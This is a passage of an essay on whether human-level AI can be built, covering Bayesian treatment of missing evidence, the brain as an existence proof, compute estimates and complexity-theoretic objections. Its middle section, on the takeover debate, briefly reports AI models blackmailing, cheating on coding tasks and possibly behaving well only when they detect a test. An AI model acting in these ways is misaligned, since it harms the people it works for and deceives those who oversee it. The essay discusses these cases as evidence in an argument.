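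Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that human-level AI can be built. She also thinks that, if it can be, there was a 2 per cent chance that it would have been built by now. On her view, the probability of seeing no such system today is 98 per cent if human-level AI can be built and 100 per cent if it cannot. By Bayes' rule, the absence of such a system should lower her 50 per cent estimate to 0.98 / (0.98 + 1), or about 49.5 per cent.

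Now suppose she considers a precursor instead, such as a program that can learn many unrelated tasks. If the claim is true, she thinks there was a 70 per cent chance that someone would have built one by now. If it is false, she thinks the chance was 30 per cent, because people might build the precursor and then get no further. If nobody has built one, her belief should fall to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7), or 30 per cent.

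| Evidence | Chance of having it by now if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Belief if it exists | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished system | 2% | 0% | 100% | 49.5% |
| Precursor | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |

A finished system would settle the question, which is why people ask for one. But she gave it only a 1 per cent chance of existing by now, all things considered, so she learns very little from its absence. The precursor can't settle the question either way, yet its absence lowers her belief about forty times as much. A sceptic who wants to test the claim should therefore ask for something the claim predicts would exist by now. Some requests are worse than useless because they ask for something that would count against the claim, as when creationists sometimes ask to see a dog give birth to a cat as evidence for evolution.

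Dreyfus made the useful kind of request for evidence when he checked Gelernter's forecast about number theory for 1963, which had failed. The failure counted against the view behind the forecast, presumably that the methods of the day would soon extend to harder mathematics. It counted much less against someone who thought AI was possible but would need different methods, because that person had predicted nothing for 1963.

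The 2 per cent in the example is a forecast about dates, and each year without AI should lower confidence more among people who expect it sooner. A forecaster in 1950 might give a 50 per cent chance that human-level AI is buildable and think that, if it is, each period of twenty years has an even chance of producing it. If no such machine has appeared, his belief that it is buildable should fall to 33 per cent by 1970, 20 per cent by 1990 and 11 per cent by 2010. Anyone who kept saying that AI was twenty years away, as many of the forecasters in Armstrong and Sotala's collection did, should have become much more doubtful over time or concluded that his schedule was wrong.

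It is often reasonable to blame the schedule when a forecast fails. Suppose he had instead given a 25 per cent chance to AI by 1970, 25 per cent to AI later and 50 per cent to its never being built. If 1970 passes without AI, his belief that AI is buildable falls from 50 to 33 per cent, but his belief that it will come later rises from 25 to 33 per cent. The early decades also deserve less weight than the later ones. Turing's computers had so little storage that few people could have expected human-level AI from them, so its absence in 1960 was hardly evidence against its feasibility.

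Neither side may choose which precursors to count after seeing which ones exist. Yudkowsky points out that even when a hypothesis is true, a minority of the evidence can easily point weakly against it. If a true claim has ten independent precursors, each with the probabilities in the table, about three should be missing. A sceptic who mentions only those three would lower a belief of 50 per cent to about 7 per cent, whereas counting all ten would raise it to about 97 per cent. Real precursors are rarely independent, so the true difference would be smaller. Even so, a list of things that machines still can't do is misleading without a list of what they have learned to do.

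### Whether the claim can be tested at all

If a claim predicts nothing until the finished machine arrives, a lack of evidence before then doesn't count against it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because they think its theory is of this kind. The three critics founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI. The book argues that methods like today's would give AIs goals very unlike ours, and that once such AIs were more powerful than people, they would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

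That is a claim about how a machine would behave, and Barnett and colleagues do not dispute that powerful AI is feasible. They expect a long middle stage in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but can't easily take over the world. Their objection matters here because someone could raise it against any claim about a machine that doesn't exist yet, including the claim that people can build it.

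They accept the main point of Yudkowsky's 2010 essay, agreeing that it "would be unreasonable" to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as evidence. They want a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, and they call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or how easily companies would get them to behave in a friendly way. They object that the two then maintained that their theory had fitted the new facts all along.

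Barnett and colleagues' objection that the theory is untestable is harder to sustain alongside their other arguments. In an online appendix to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour as support for their theory, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by an earlier Claude model and a period when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human failings rather than alien ones, so the list supports the opposite conclusion. They add that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch them plotting to kill everyone, although the theory would most naturally predict that they would. If these observations count against the theory, it is testable. The more defensible complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares do not say in advance which observations would change their minds.

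S.K. replied to the point about plotting in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, arguing that no known model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. This argument has the same form as the one about time cameras. If a model can't take over, we should expect it not to try, whatever its goals are, so its failure to try is weak evidence about those goals.

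That reply works for attempts to take over the world, but not for smaller things a model can already do. If training regularly produces strange goals, some of them should be visible in ordinary use. S.K. accepted this and gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit, something hardly any human would do. This is at least the right kind of evidence, but its strength is much less clear, because a model might also pick up an odd habit from its training text without having any lasting goal.

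In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one reader argued that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The reader also complained that when researchers do produce such behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. A logical argument of this kind can be sound, but its conclusion is only as probable as its premises, and people can test some of those on existing systems. Moreover, if a model's good behaviour today is no evidence against the theory, its bad behaviour is no evidence for it, because a test that could only raise someone's belief would break the averaging rule. Anyone who became more worried on learning of the blackmail should have been ready to become less worried if the model had refused to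 do it.

Yudkowsky has also argued that it can be easier to predict where something will end up than how it will get there. For example, nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Physicists have good reason to trust that figure because the same theory implies that about half of a large sample will decay in the first minute, which they can check by counting. Climate scientists who forecast temperatures for 2100 also have forecasts for 2040. Someone who believes that human-level AI is buildable doesn't have to name a year, but he should expect programs to manage more kinds of intellectual work as computers and methods improve. If they stopped doing so for several decades despite steady investment, he should become less confident.

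Many missing observations have a good excuse. The lack of time cameras is a good excuse for having no film of evolution, because anyone can confirm it without first deciding whether evolution is true. Other excuses are harder to check. S.K. suggests, for example, that current models probably detect when researchers are testing them, which would make their good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Researchers can partly check this by comparing how a model behaves when it shows signs of detecting a test and when it doesn't.

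An unchecked excuse for missing evidence should only partly protect a claim. Suppose that if a claim is true, a certain result has a 90 per cent chance of appearing unless an obstacle prevents it, and that if the claim is false, the result never appears. The obstacle seemed 20 per cent likely in advance. If the result doesn't appear, someone who was 50 per cent confident in the claim should drop to about 22 per cent. If they then confirm that the obstacle was there, and its presence has nothing to do with whether the claim is true, they should return to 50 per cent. Merely assuming that the obstacle was there doesn't justify staying at 50 per cent.

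### What people mean by "no evidence"

"There is no evidence that people can build human-level AI" can mean that nobody has looked for any. Nobody had seen a crater on the far side of the Moon until the Soviet probe Luna 3 photographed it in 1959. That was no reason to doubt that it had craters, because people would have seen none whether or not the craters existed.

The same sentence can mean that people have looked and found nothing. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who had correctly predicted the position of Neptune, proposed that an unknown planet inside Mercury's orbit was disturbing Mercury's motion. Astronomers searched for it for decades and never confirmed a sighting. The more likely a search was to find the planet, the more its failure should lower belief that the planet exists. If the search had a 90 per cent chance of finding the planet and could not raise a false alarm,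 a belief of 50 per cent should fall to about 9 per cent. If it had only a 10 per cent chance, belief should fall to about 47 per cent. By the same reasoning, the failed translation programs of the 1950s and 1960s should have greatly lowered confidence in machine translation among people who thought a dictionary and some grammar would be enough, but only slightly among people who thought it needed much more computing power.

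Often, though, people who say there is no evidence mean that there is only indirect evidence. For example, nobody has run a trial comparing jumps from an aircraft at 3,000 metres with and without a parachute. The evidence that parachutes save lives comes from the physics of falling and from accidents, and few people would want more evidence before using one. Indirect evidence can also be poor, as it was for Le Verrier's second planet, so it still needs checking.

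Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to a similar confusion when he answered a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He argued that a lack of proof is a fact about the list of arguments for an idea, not an argument against it. If someone thinks a claim is 1 per cent likely and then hears a bad argument for it, her doubt comes from her low prior, not from the bad argument. Harms accepted that missing evidence can count against a hypothesis that predicted it. If an argument for doom had implied that every AI the size of Claude would be obviously sociopathic, critics could fairly point out that this hadn't happened.

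One reader answered that a whole book by leading advocates should contain the best available evidence, so if it fails to convince, its thesis is less likely to be true. The reader is right if a true thesis would probably have convincing evidence behind it by now. Otherwise, even the best possible book could offer only indirect evidence, and its failure to convince would be little reason to doubt the thesis.

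## The argument from existing knowledge that human-level AI is possible

The best indirect evidence for human-level AI is the human brain. A lump of tissue that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts already does all the intellectual work people do, so no law of nature forbids a physical object from doing it. This makes the brain an existence proof. Getting from there to a machine that people can build takes four premises:

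1. The brain produces human intelligence.
2. The brain is a physical system.
3. A computer can reproduce the processes that matter closely enough.
4. People can build and program such a computer.

The argument has four premises: the brain produces intelligence, the brain is physical, a computer could do the same work as the brain, and people could build such a computer. If all four are true, people could build human-level AI. Few scientists dispute the first, since a small stroke can take away a person's speech and an anaesthetic can stop thought. Most also accept the second. The serious arguments are about the third and fourth.

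### Emulation and evolution

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defended a more careful version, which he called the emulation argument. He claimed that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long (within centuries), and that if they do, there will be human-level AI. By a machine he meant a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, as those of the heart and kidneys do. To emulate the brain is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The conclusion also assumes that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build AI, stops people from using this ability.

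Chalmers gave two reasons to think people will be able to emulate the brain. One is that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes, and therefore anything made of them, to any desired precision. The other is that biologists keep getting better at understanding and simulating living systems, with no apparent limit. The first reason shows at most that emulation is possible in principle, because it ignores the resources that emulation would require. The second concerns what people can actually build, but it assumes that a trend will continue, and many trends in the history of AI have stopped.

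Chalmers's evolutionary argument doesn't require copying a brain. Evolution produced human-level intelligence by variation and selection, without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce it much faster. A critic could reply that evolution needed an enormously complex history or enormous luck. Chalmers restated the premise in reply, saying that evolution produced intelligence mechanically and without miracles. This clarifies what the critic has to deny, but it doesn't show that evolution wasn't lucky.

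It is hard to rule out that intelligence evolved on Earth by luck, because anyone who asks how likely it was must live on a planet where it evolved. That would be true whether intelligence arises on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion, so our own existence is weak evidence about the odds. Octopuses and crows are better evidence, since their ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago and both can solve unfamiliar puzzles. Some problem-solving ability has apparently evolved several times, although only one lineage on Earth has reached the human level.

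Muehlhauser and Salamon relied more on trends than on the nature of the brain. They argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and pointed to faster hardware, better algorithms, larger datasets and progress in neuroscience. They also listed things that could slow the work, such as computer chips no longer improving steadily and the easier problems running out. This kind of evidence is relevant to whether people can find the right program, which the existence of the brain can't settle. Chalmers thought software was the main obstacle and wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He also said the field's failed predictions should make people revise their prior beliefs significantly, though he still thought the evidence distinctly favoured the view that AI will eventually be possible.

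### Whether a computer can reproduce thought

The most direct way to resist the argument is to say that part of the mind isn't physical and that this part affects what people do. If so, nobody would know whether a machine could replace it. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness isn't physical, but he saw little evidence that anything nonphysical affects behaviour in a way no machine could reproduce. He added that people know too little about the brain to consider the matter entirely settled.

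The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the brain is physical but denies that a computer can do everything it does. His argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Suppose a mathematician recognises mathematical truths by following such rules and knows that the rules are sound. She can then work out that the statement they cannot prove is true. So no rules that she could know to be sound fully describe how she recognises mathematical truths. Penrose infers that her thinking is not computation.

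Most logicians who have examined the argument reject that last step. The mathematician might be following rules too complicated for her to check, or rules that sometimes lead her into error, as real mathematicians' methods do. Penrose also needed a physical process that no computer can simulate, and he suggested one involving quantum effects inside neurons. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that these quantum states would last less than a trillionth of a second in the warm, wet brain, whereas a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Penrose's collaborator Stuart Hameroff disputed the calculation.

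Even if Penrose is right, his view doesn't rule out human-level AI. Chalmers pointed out that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain uses some special quantum process, people might one day build a device that uses it too. But nobody knows how to make such a device, so anyone who accepted Penrose's view would have much less reason to think that human-level AI can be built.

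A more recent objection, in Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), does not depend on unusual physics. Landgrebe and Smith, who call themselves strict materialists, deny that anyone could obtain the equations and starting conditions needed to compute the brain's behaviour. They do not claim that the behaviour would be uncomputable given those inputs. A full quantum simulation would require the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and a description of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Some defenders of AI rely on the principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, but Landgrebe and Smith observe that this is only a conjecture about physics.

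Landgrebe and Smith also think that no machine could learn the right model from data, because human behaviour is not ergodic. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a simple gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average over all players grows by 5 per cent a round, but if a player wins as often as she loses, her money shrinks by about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, yet a player who has won exactly 50 of them has 52 cents. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings change in ways that past data never fully represent, so a machine's good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

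The lack of a guarantee does not prove that a machine will fail. People also learn from a limited past, with no guarantee that it will prepare them for what comes next. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the brain can respond adequately to new situations without preparation. If the brain is physical, then at least one physical mechanism can do this. Their conclusion follows only if building an equivalent machine first requires an adequate mathematical model of the brain's total behaviour, but evolution produced the brain without one. An emulation also wouldn't have to predict a particular person's future to be intelligent, just as identical twins are both intelligent even though they live different lives.

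Landgrebe and Smith's argument does lead them to a testable prediction, that machines won't cope with strings of text absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because language models routinely answer questions that nobody has asked before in the same words. The problems at the 2025 Olympiad were also new. A defender could reply that the problems were of a familiar kind, but the prediction would then need a definition of "familiar" that doesn't depend on whether the machine succeeded. Landgrebe and Smith are more persuasive about test scores. They report that OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. But as they concede, a flawed test can't show that an ability is absent.

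### Simulated thought and simulated sugar

In 2010 Yudkowsky debated the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci on Bloggingheads.tv. Pigliucci granted that chemists understand photosynthesis well enough to simulate it on a computer, but said the simulation would never produce sugar, because photosynthesis needs particular chemicals as well as the right sequence of steps. He thought the mind might also depend on the brain's materials, so a computer that simulated a brain might not produce a mind. Yudkowsky replied that thinking is more like arithmetic, since a simulated calculator that multiplies 7 by 8 gets 56, which is as good an answer as a real calculator's.

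The right comparison depends on what the brain is supposed to produce. A plant produces a substance, but an engineer produces a design, and builders could use a good design whether it came from a brain or a simulation of one. The pseudonymous blogger Disagreeable Me made this point in *consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013), comparing the brain's output to a novel, which is the same novel in paperback or as an audio book. He acknowledged that the brain also produces hormones and other chemicals, but thought an electronic replacement could do without them if something else performed their function in processing information.

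Pigliucci's comparison is more relevant to consciousness. If consciousness depends on the brain's chemistry, a perfect simulation might solve every problem the brain can solve and still feel nothing. Yudkowsky's comparison with arithmetic doesn't rule this out, because the dispute is over whether consciousness resembles arithmetic or sugar. Disagreeable Me argued that if a brain could do its work without consciousness, consciousness would not have needed to evolve, so consciousness and the brain's work are probably inseparable. One of his readers objected that evolution produces many side effects, and that a conscious brain might have been easier to evolve than an equally clever unconscious one. Disagreeable Me agreed that his argument was not conclusive.

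The debaters never fully separated the two subjects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the conversation in *New Transcript* as being about the intelligence explosion, but its *index of transcripts* (2013) lists it as "on consciousness and uploading". Uploading means copying a person's mind to a computer. Anyone considering it has good reason to care whether the copy would be conscious, but someone who only wants to know whether a machine could do a scientist's job doesn't need to settle that question. Chalmers therefore defined intelligence, for his argument, as behaviour and dispositions to behave. This let him set aside Searle's objection, since a program that behaved intelligently without understanding anything would still transform the world.

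### How much computation the brain performs

Disagreeable Me thought AI should be possible in principle but had no idea how feasible it might be. Feasibility depends partly on how much hardware AI requires, which researchers have tried to estimate in several ways.

In the 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He judged that robot vision programs needed about a billion instructions per second to detect edges and motion as well as the retina does. The whole brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina's nerve tissue. He rounded this up to 100,000 and multiplied to get about 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the brain.

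Another method is to count signals between neurons. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which neurons influence one another. If an average synapse passes on between 0.1 and 1 signal per second, and a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is:

lowest estimate: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ operations per second

highest estimate: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ operations per second

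Joseph Carlsmith gave this range in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, alongside estimates from other methods. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software.

The computing power needed rises steeply if more of the brain's detail matters. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked out the requirements for different levels of detail in a 2008 study of brain emulation, which Chalmers cited.

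| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons (Carlsmith) | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scaling up from the retina (Moravec) | 10¹⁴ |
| Emulation of a network of firing neurons (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10¹⁸ |
| Emulation of electrical activity within each neuron (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²² |
| Emulation of individual molecules (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10⁴³ |

These figures span thirty orders of magnitude. A single AI chip of 2022 could perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at low precision, and that year the American supercomputer Frontier became the first on the official ranking to exceed 10¹⁸ at high precision. If only the signals between neurons matter, the hardware already exists. If the electrical activity inside each neuron also matters, the task would take the equivalent of about ten thousand Frontiers. No computer in prospect could track every molecule.

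The premises about reproducing the brain and building the computer therefore depend on each other. Someone who defends the possibility of simulation by appealing to the physics of particles has chosen a level of detail that requires more computing power than anyone can obtain. A simulation that requires less is only useful if most of the detail can be left out. There is some reason to think it can be. Heat constantly jostles the brain's molecules, and cells replace many of them, without destroying the person's abilities, so intelligence can't depend on the molecules' exact positions. But a simulation might still have to include the electrical activity inside each neuron.

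Enough hardware also doesn't guarantee success. In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a roundworm with only 302 neurons. A laptop could run a simple simulation of so few cells, yet decades later simulations still reproduced only parts of the worm's behaviour. Researchers knew which neurons were connected but not enough about how strongly each one affected the next. An AI that doesn't copy a brain would avoid this difficulty, but its builders would have to find another program that works.

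### A proof that points the other way

Sceptics also argue from theory. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought is, or can be understood as, a form of computation, and so do not dispute that human-level AI is possible in principle. But they say they have proved that training a program on data about human behaviour cannot feasibly create it, now or in the near future.

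They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She has perfect data about what people do in different situations, and she can use any method of machine learning, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves approximately like a person. The standard looks very low. If B is the set of all available behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might display in situation s, her program A has to satisfy:

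probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the success rate of someone who picks a behaviour at random. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might display ten of them, it is 1 per cent. The margin ε(n) may be small. It may also shrink as n, the length of the situation's description, increases, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia's method must also find such a program with non-negligible probability.

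The proof connects Dr. Ingenia's task with an older problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. It starts with a supply of examples, each a string of bits with a one-bit answer. Either a short, efficient program predicts every answer correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the problem is to determine which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that worked on any examples, she could apply it to these and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that clearly beat chance would show that the answers were predictable. She would then have a fast solution to an intractable problem, so her method can't exist.

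The task is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also provide fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but they haven't proved it, so the result depends on that belief. Intractable problems quickly become impractical to solve as they grow. If the number of steps doubles with each additional bit of input, for example, an input of 100 bits takes about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a computer as fast as Frontier about 40,000 years. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They don't regard today's impressive systems as counterexamples, because they expect performance to break down as situations become more complex.

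*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. They describe Dr. Ingenia's data as human behaviour, but their proof requires a method that works on any examples a computer can generate efficiently. Human behaviour is far more orderly than such examples have to be. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and people who write mostly produce recognisable sentences. An unlearnable set of examples might use a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles each input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result. Even if no method can learn every such set, one might still be able to learn how people behave.

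To show the mistake, Guerzhoy replaced human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no program can feasibly learn to label these photographs. But a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. Guerzhoy drew a parallel with a standard problem in logic, which asks whether a list of conditions can all be true together. This problem is NP-hard in general but easy when each condition mentions only two variables, so anyone who wants to show that a particular list is hard has to examine that list.

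He doubted that anyone could easily repair the proof. A repair would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. The design of the 2012 network suited natural images, and some other design might suit human behaviour. Another approach would be to show that people sometimes follow procedures too complex to learn from examples. But people have limited memory and often carry out such procedures on paper, and a program might learn these procedures much more easily if it could see the intermediate steps.

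Guerzhoy did not claim to have proved that a machine can learn to behave like a person. After his reply, the theorem still rules out a universal learning method, provided that the standard belief about NP-hard problems is correct. Whether a method could learn human behaviour in particular remains open. Children learn much of their behaviour from other people, but they start with brains shaped by evolution. Their learning therefore shows only that some inductive bias is good enough, not that engineers can find it.

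Both Chalmers and van Rooij and colleagues apply a general result to the human case, so willingness to reason from theory doesn't distinguish those who believe in human-level AI from those who doubt it. The two results differ in how well they transfer. If a computer can simulate every physical process, it can simulate the brain, because the brain is a physical process. But a class of problems can be hard as a whole even though many of its members are easy, so a result about the class may not apply to the human case. Chalmers's step is valid but ignores how much computation the simulation would need. Van Rooij and colleagues do address the amount of computation needed, but their proof is missing a step.

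### Building what nobody understands

Many people have the simpler doubt that nobody understands intelligence well enough to build it. The writer Oscar Davies (2025) raised it against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty*. He noted that Yudkowsky and Soares call humanity's knowledge of how intelligence works "dismal" and the AI of the time shallow compared with a twelve-year-old, yet predict machines cleverer than people. They reply in the book that people can grow such machines without understanding them, but Davies considers this answer empty.

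Evolution is a clear counterexample to the rule that making something requires understanding it, since it produced intelligence without any understanding. People have also made many useful things before they could explain them. Farmers bred better cattle for thousands of years without knowing about genes, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. In both cases, people could tell which results were better and keep them.

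Engineers train neural networks in a similar way. Suppose a network has one adjustable number, w, and multiplies its input by w. An engineer wants it to turn 2 into 6, and starts with w = 1. The network gives 2, which is 4 too low. A standard rule changes w by one tenth of the error times the input, so w becomes 1.8. The next answer is 3.6, and w becomes 2.28. After many repetitions, w settles at 3, without the engineer having to specify that number. Anyone can see what this network has learned, but a large language model has billions of such numbers, and its engineers can't read off from them how it translates a sentence. They can train a good translator without knowing all the rules it uses.

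Davies objects that people do understand what AI does, because programmers wrote the program. He says the program counts which items appear together in its data and reproduces the most frequent combinations. But programmers wrote only the training procedure and the arithmetic. Training sets the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A language model also doesn't simply look up frequent combinations, since it can continue a sentence that appears nowhere in its data. Knowing that a network multiplies and adds numbers reveals little about what it can do, just as knowing that neurons exchange charged particles wouldn't tell anyone that people can do algebra.

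Davies makes a better argument when he complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why success at tasks like chess and predicting protein structures should carry over to scientific discovery. The first two tasks have clear goals and plenty of data, so an engineer can measure each error and reduce it. Scientific discovery often has neither. This is a fair criticism of any argument that relies on chess. However, training doesn't always have to measure the ability that people want. Engineers first train language models to predict the next piece of text, and the models acquire some ability to translate and write programs. Evolution favoured animals that left more descendants, and it produced humans, who can do mathematics. These examples show that a narrow measure can produce broad abilities, but not that today's methods will produce all the abilities people have.

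Readers disagreed about whether Davies had criticised the right claim. Alexander Herwix replied that the book's title begins with "if", so the book doesn't have to explain how anyone would build the machine. Yarrow Bouchard answered that the book also calls for a worldwide halt to AI research, which makes sense only if such a machine is likely fairly soon. Bouchard is right that the probability matters to the proposal. A lack of understanding makes it harder to tell how close anyone is to building human-level AI, though it doesn't make human-level AI impossible.

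### How far the argument reaches

The argument from the brain strongly supports the claim that human-level AI is possible in principle. Anyone who rejects it has to claim, with little evidence, either that a nonphysical part of the mind does work that no machine could do, or that the brain uses a physical process that no artificial device could use.

The case that people can build human-level AI is weaker but still substantial. Hardware is probably not the obstacle if signals between neurons are the right level of detail, and evolution and trained networks show that builders don't need a full theory of intelligence. But builders still have to find a program or training method that works, and no general fact about brains or physics guarantees that they will. The case therefore also depends on precursor evidence, such as what trained networks can already do.

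The argument doesn't show when human-level AI will arrive, because its four premises could all be true whether people build it in ten years or five hundred.

The argument doesn't establish that superintelligence is possible either, because the brain shows only that the abilities brains have are possible. Chalmers needed two further premises to reach that conclusion. The first is that people will create human-level AI by a method they can extend to produce something more intelligent. Emulation may not be such a method, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. The second is that each improvement in intelligence brings a proportionate improvement in the ability to design the next machine. Chalmers acknowledged that this premise might be false. For example, if the first improvement is 10 per cent and each later one is half the size of the one before, intelligence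 will level off about 21 per cent above where it started, which is the kind of pattern Caplan expected.

The premises also don't imply anything about how the machine would behave. An emulation of a kind person would presumably start out kind, while a trained network might have goals unlike any person's, and either could count as human-level AI.

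## What can be known about machines not yet built

The brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but it doesn't give engineers a design. Sometimes engineers can calculate how a design would behave but have no means of building it. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, built his career on such designs and called the work exploratory engineering.

One of Drexler's early designs was Lightsail, a sheet of thin metal film a few kilometres across that sunlight would push through space. *Exploratory Engineering and Solar Sailing* (McCray, 2015) describes how he worked out how to rig and steer it, made small pieces of the film in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and filed for a patent in 1980. Nobody could have launched or unfolded such a sail at the time, but the force on it could be calculated, because physicists had measured the pressure of light around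 1900. On a mirror facing the Sun at the Earth's distance, that pressure is about nine millionths of a newton per square metre. Sunlight would therefore push a sail three kilometres across with a force of about 64 newtons, roughly the weight of a 6.5-kilogram suitcase, for as long as the Sun shone on it. In 2010 the Japanese probe IKAROS accelerated on sunlight, with a sail 14 metres on each side.

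### Drexler's procedure

Drexler, in *Nanosystems*, his 1992 textbook on molecular machines, gave the method an appendix of its own, where he also called it theoretical applied science. As a procedure it has five steps:

1. Use only theories that experiments have tested thoroughly.
2. Choose a design that is easy to analyse, even if a cleverer one would perform better.
3. Reject any design that needs a material stronger than those already known.
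4. Leave wide margins for whatever the analysis omits.
5. Conclude only that people could build something at least this good, if they had the tools.

If one ordinary design can lift a tonne, then a machine that lifts a tonne is possible, and a better design can only raise the figure. Drexler therefore claimed lower bounds on performance. A claim about the best possible machine is much harder to defend, because it has to cover every design, including those nobody has imagined.

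Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, stressed that the method shows what can happen and does not predict what will. He gave two examples outside its scope: designing a wormhole, which relies on physics that is too new, and forecasting a breakthrough in long-range weather prediction, which relies on a theory that scientists have yet to find. Predicting a new theory differs from applying an old one. The second example matters for AI because some arguments about future machines assume that someone will discover how to build them.

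### Rockets before Sputnik

Drexler's example of the method is spaceflight. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes him as saying that in the early twentieth century nobody had the metalworking skill to build a large rocket. But engineers understood propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminium structure. Those who studied the matter were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

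The calculation starts from an equation that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published in 1903:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second. Some 7.8 of that is the speed of the orbit itself, and the rest makes up for gravity and air resistance on the way. Liquid hydrogen burning in liquid oxygen, which Tsiolkovsky proposed, gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. The required ratio of masses is therefore:

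starting mass / final mass = e^(9.4 / 4.4) ≈ 8.5

Each tonne that reaches orbit needs about 7.5 tonnes of propellant, so only 11.8 per cent of the starting mass can get there. If the tanks and engines make up 12 per cent of the starting mass, a single-stage rocket narrowly fails to reach orbit, even without cargo.

A rocket with two stages could carry cargo. If each stage provides half the speed, its mass ratio is only e^(4.7 / 4.4), or about 2.9, which leaves 34.4 per cent of its starting mass. The structure accounts for 12 per cent, so 22.4 per cent remains for whatever the stage carries. The lower stage carries the upper one, so the cargo is 22.4 per cent of 22.4 per cent, or 5 per cent of the launch mass. The structure could weigh almost three times as much as assumed before the cargo disappeared. An engineer who doubted her estimate of the structure's weight could therefore still trust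 the conclusion about two stages, but not the one about a single stage.

Correct physics can also lead to a wrong answer. In 1926 the chemist A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth, whereas a gram of nitroglycerine releases fewer than 1,500. He concluded that a flight to the moon was basically impossible. Both figures were about right, but the explosive doesn't have to escape, because a rocket burns most of its propellant early and leaves the exhaust behind. Bickerton mistook an argument against one kind of vehicle for an argument against all of them, and anyone who argues from theory that something can't be done risks the same mistake.

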